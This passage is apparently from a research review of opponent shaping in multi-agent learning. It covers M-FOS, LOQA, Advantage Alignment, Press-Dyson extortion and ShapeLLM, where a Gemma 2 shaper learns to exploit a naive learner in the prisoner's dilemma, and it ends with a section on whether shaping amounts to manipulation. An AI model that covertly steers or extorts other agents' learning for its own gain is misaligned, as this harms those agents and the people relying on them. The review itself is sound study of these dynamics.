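Learning this way takes a lot of practice. In the small games, a PPO batch held 4,096 runs of 100 episodes each, so the shaper saw about 400,000 opponent updates per batch. These took little compute because a formula gave the exact return for each pair of policies. In the Coin Game, the agents had to play every move, and a batch of 512 games, each 16 steps long and repeated over 16 episodes, came to about 131,000 moves. A simulator can reset the opponent thousands of times, but a real competitor will not repeatedly forget what it has learned and start again.

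M-FOS also needs a fast learner and a slow one, with the roles assigned in advance. The opponent updates after every episode, while the shaper changes its outer policy only after a full run. If two M-FOS agents train together, each one's outer policy changes while the other is learning to respond to it, so the outer learning problem becomes non-stationary. Lu and colleagues addressed this by training M-FOS against naive learners at first and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise describes M-FOS as commonly learning to exploit naive learners but developing reciprocity when trained against itself.

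### Steering an opponent through its action values

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, found a cheaper route. They make an assumption about how the opponent chooses its actions, and none about the size or form of its learning steps. If Q²(s, b) is the return that the opponent can expect after taking action b in state s, a LOQA agent assumes that the opponent chooses b with probability

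$$\hat\pi^2(b \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'} \exp Q^2(s,b')}.$$

When cooperating and defecting have equal values, the opponent picks each half the time. If cooperating becomes worth one point more than defecting, the opponent cooperates 73% of the time. Agent 1 can change these values by changing how it responds, for example by defecting more often after a defection. It estimates the effect from games it has already played, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary policy update.

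LOQA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the 3 × 3 Coin Game they averaged 0.3 points per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate, and lost only 0.05 against an agent that takes every coin. The method's main advantage appeared on larger grids, where an agent must make several moves in a row to retaliate. Aghajohari and colleagues set a threshold that required both cooperation and resistance to exploitation. All three LOQA runs met it on every grid up to 6 × 6, and two met it on the 7 × 7 grid. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than 3 × 3. The comparison somewhat favours LOQA, because the researchers enlarged LOQA's batches but kept the published settings for the other two methods.

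A LOQA agent can't shape an opponent whose actions don't follow its action values, such as a fixed program. The method also works only when agents choose from a list of separate actions.

#### Multiplying advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced LOQA's calculation to a small change in a standard learning rule. Many algorithms make an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the agent does with that action than it expected to do on average. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

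$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t,$$

where A¹ and A² are the two agents' advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. The expression in brackets adds up how well the game has gone for agent 1 so far. The formula multiplies this by how good the current actions are for the opponent, so the added term pushes agent 1 in these directions:

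| Agent 1's game so far | Action that helps the opponent | Action that hurts the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

The product rewards returning favours and retaliating for harm. Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, and cooperating now would leave agent 1 half a point worse off and the opponent one point better off. If agent 1 did one point better than expected in the only earlier round, its modified advantage is −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31, and it learns to cooperate more. If it did one point worse than expected, its modified advantage is −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31, and it learns to cooperate less.

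Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's update has a similar form under certain conditions on how agents store their policies, and that LOQA's differs only by a factor inside the sum. They also proved that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so it won't push agents away from one. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't guarantee cooperation.

The agent still needs to know or estimate the opponent's rewards, since A² depends on them. This mattered in a bargaining game where two agents bid for items, each worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. Duque and colleagues made these values public so that Advantage Alignment wouldn't have information the competing methods lacked. If both agents bid the maximum for everything, they split each item evenly and earn 3 each over a pair of items. If each bids low for the item it values less, they earn about 4.3 each.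 PPO agents bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated, even with agents that exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation.

The method also worked in a much larger game, in which seven agents see only their surroundings and gather apples. If the agents pick a patch bare, its apples stop growing back. The best agent from ten Advantage Alignment training runs scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit others scores 1. A typical run may have done worse.

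#### A climate-investment game

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation in which five companies and three investors manage their money over a century. Companies can spend capital to reduce climate risk for all of them. With the original settings, the game posed little dilemma. Even investors who cared almost only about companies' environmental scores ended up with about the same spending and wealth as selfish ones. The researchers therefore made each dollar of climate spending 70 times as effective.

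In this modified game, Advantage Alignment agents finished with more total wealth than any of the PPO agents, including those with an added environmental incentive. They lowered the final risk to 0.48, the minimum the simulation allows, while spending less than the PPO agents. They shared the cost and spent when the risk was rising.

It is unclear how much of this came from overcoming selfishness. In a social dilemma, selfish companies would be expected to spend too little, but the PPO agents spent too much even without an incentive. Advantage Alignment's gain may therefore reflect better timing and coordination. The researchers also point out that early in training, agents tend to underestimate their future returns, which makes their past advantages look positive. The extra term then acts like a bonus for helping others, whatever the others have done. All the companies shared one set of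 parameters during training, which real competitors wouldn't.

### Extortion, and what happens when both sides try it

M-FOS also rediscovered a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson had described in 2012. They proved that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can use a fixed policy to enforce a linear relationship between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. In the extortionate version, the opponent does best by cooperating, but the extorter keeps the larger share of the gain.

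For the payoffs used here, the following policy takes three points above mutual defection for every one that the opponent gets.

| Last round | Extorter's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0.3 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

In the long run, an opponent that always defects earns −2, and so does the extorter. If the opponent tosses a coin each round to decide whether to cooperate, it earns −1.79 and the extorter earns −1.36. If it always cooperates, it earns −1.57, its best possible result, and the extorter earns −0.71. A learner that follows its own rewards will therefore move towards cooperating, and the extorter will gain three points for each point the learner gains.

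Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS against an opponent that saw M-FOS's next policy and computed the best reply to it. Constantly switching policies could not work against this opponent. M-FOS instead found a policy close to Press and Dyson's and earned −0.71, the same as the threefold extorter in this example.

Two extorters with fixed policies do badly together, because once both have defected, neither cooperates again and both earn −2. But if they can still learn, each has a reason to cooperate more, because the other's policy ensures that any cooperation raises both scores.

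In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues built an explanation of cooperation on this point, in work on learning-aware policy gradients. Their agents use ordinary policy gradients but count rewards over a period long enough to include several of the other agent's updates. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, summarise the argument in three steps:

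1. The best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, so an agent that meets naive learners has a reason to become an extorter.
2. When two such agents meet, each tries to push the other towards cooperation, and both end up cooperating more.
3. The population must therefore contain both kinds of agent. Naive learners draw the shapers away from mutual defection, and other shapers turn their extortion into cooperation.

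### Agents that learn within a single game

Weis and colleagues, a team mostly at Google, asked whether one agent could be both a fast and a slow learner. Their agents are sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game, so they can adapt to an opponent during play while their weights stay fixed. This in-context learning makes an agent a fast learner within each game, and it is also a slow learner because training gradually changes its weights between games.

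The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds. Each payoff was 2 higher than the one used here, so mutual cooperation gave 1 and mutual defection 0. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent with a one-round memory and five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

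The experiments used two learning algorithms, advantage actor-critic (A2C), which is a standard method, and Predictive Policy Improvement, which trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, the Predictive Policy Improvement agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, then favours the actions that led to higher simulated returns. On average over ten training runs, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both algorithms.

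#### Three tests of the mechanism

Weis and colleagues then tested each link in the explanation separately.

An agent was first trained only against random fixed opponents. This diversity taught it to adapt, so when it later met particular strategies, it identified each one and switched to the best reply during the game.

Next they froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, exploiting the frozen agent's adaptation to draw it into unequal cooperation. With Predictive Policy Improvement, the extorter earned about 0.9 per round, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. It got a larger share of a smaller total. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25, but it played irregularly, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it found a complex trick specific to this opponent.

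Finally, two extorters played each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within the game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change. Pairs trained with Predictive Policy Improvement became cooperative. Pairs trained with A2C also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection.

The three tests support the explanation well for Predictive Policy Improvement and less well for A2C. All three used one game and small networks, so they are only indirect evidence about large language models, which also learn in context.

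#### When agents know whom they face

Another experiment removed the need to identify the opponent. At the start of each game, the agent received the opponent's complete policy if the opponent was fixed, or a row of zeros if it was another learner. The zeros indicated only that the opponent was a learner. The mix of opponents stayed the same.

The learners now ended in mutual defection. They did the same in a separate experiment without any fixed opponents.

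These two failures probably have the same cause. An agent that knows a fixed opponent's policy can play the best reply from the first round without learning to infer how its opponent plays. An agent that sees the row of zeros can develop a separate way of playing against learners. It doesn't have to work out whether its partner is a fixed strategy that would reward cooperation, so it learns to play other learners almost as if the fixed opponents were absent. Because neither learner learns to adapt during a game, neither can extort the other, and they lack the pressure that would have led them to cooperate.

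More disclosure can hurt agents. Agents that were given each fixed opponent's policy throughout training, and told which opponents were learners, ended up worse off with each other than agents that had to find this out for themselves. A fixed opponent's policy is the fullest disclosure possible. It was true, sending it carried no penalty, and in any single game it could only help the receiver choose a reply.

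But the experiment doesn't show that learners should hide their plans from each other, because no learner disclosed a plan. The row of zeros contained no information about what the other learner would do. Openness was associated with more cooperation among LOLA agents that could read each other's policies, but not among Hutter's naive learners, which were equally open.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because it revealed the fixed opponents' policies and let agents tell learners from everyone else. If agents given only the label "fixed" or "learner" still defected, the label alone would be enough to cause the harm. Giving each learner the other's current policy would directly test disclosure between learners. Revealing the information only after agents had learned to cooperate would also be useful, because information that stops agents from learning to cooperate may do no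 harm once they know how.

### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests whether one language model can shape another through its moves alone. It adapts M-FOS into a method called ShapeLLM. M-FOS uses a separate outer network to track the opponent's learning, but ShapeLLM puts this information in the prompt. The shaper reads the result of the last round and a running count of all outcomes so far, such as how many times both players cooperated.

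Both players were copies of the small, 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and each chose its action by answering with a single word or letter. They played five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated its weights after every episode and the shaper only after all five. After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives average rewards per round.

| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
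|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a shaper that prefers mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper at first cooperated often enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly cooperated less until it was defecting nearly all the time. This went further than extortion, in which the extorted player does best by cooperating. Here the opponent could have raised its score from 0.10 to about 1 by defecting, but it was probably defecting so rarely by then that its training gave it little chance to discover this.

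Shapers did about as well whether their opponents started out more cooperative or less cooperative. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play was not enough to produce the effect, so the slower updates mattered too.

The stag hunt is the clearest case of helpful shaping. Pairs of naive learners settled on hare in 90% of runs, while a shaper reliably led its opponent to stag, which gave both a higher payoff. The cooperative result in the prisoner's dilemma is weaker evidence because the researchers had changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation rewarded it most. With those payoffs, the shaper brought about cooperation, but a self-interested shaper exploited its opponent in the same game.

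Every shaper in these experiments faced a naive learner, so the results don't show how two language-model shapers would affect each other. The models also could not talk to each other. The paper suggests that announcing intentions or negotiating before a move might strengthen shaping, weaken it or change its character.

### Is shaping just manipulation?

Researchers in the field sometimes describe shaping as manipulation themselves. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines it as acting to "manipulate" another player's learning, and the ethics statement in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* warns that agents could manipulate others' learning for their own advantage. The objection that shaping is manipulative has force because the shaped agent has little chance to notice it. An agent that hears an announcement can ask why the sender wants it to believe the message,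 but a shaped agent receives no message and follows its own rewards, which the shaper has arranged.

Shaping can leave the other agent better off. The naive learner in the stag hunt tripled its reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner also does better with a LOLA agent than with another naive learner. But it does worse with M-FOS, so the benefit depends on the game and the shaper's goal.

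A more general reply is that when both agents can shape each other, neither can keep exploiting the other, and their attempts to do so push both towards cooperation. M-FOS agents that trained together ended close to full cooperation, and Weis and colleagues traced the same process step by step. On this view, the danger comes from agents' unequal ability to shape each other, and the remedy is for more agents to learn how.

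This is a reasonable answer for agents of similar ability, but it isn't reliable even for them, as the A2C pairs that fell back into defection and the LOLA pairs that crashed in chicken show. It helps a weaker agent less. Against a naive learner, M-FOS scored 1.49 points per round more than mutual defection would give. It scored 1.27 more against a LOLA agent but only 0.99 more against another M-FOS agent, so its owner would do best to seek out weaker opponents.

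Lu and colleagues mention that an agent could defend itself by refusing to cooperate until the extorter changes its policy, if the agent understands that the extorter can change. But against the threefold extorter, the agent would earn −2 per round instead of −1.57 for as long as it held out, and it would gain nothing if the extorter had stopped learning.
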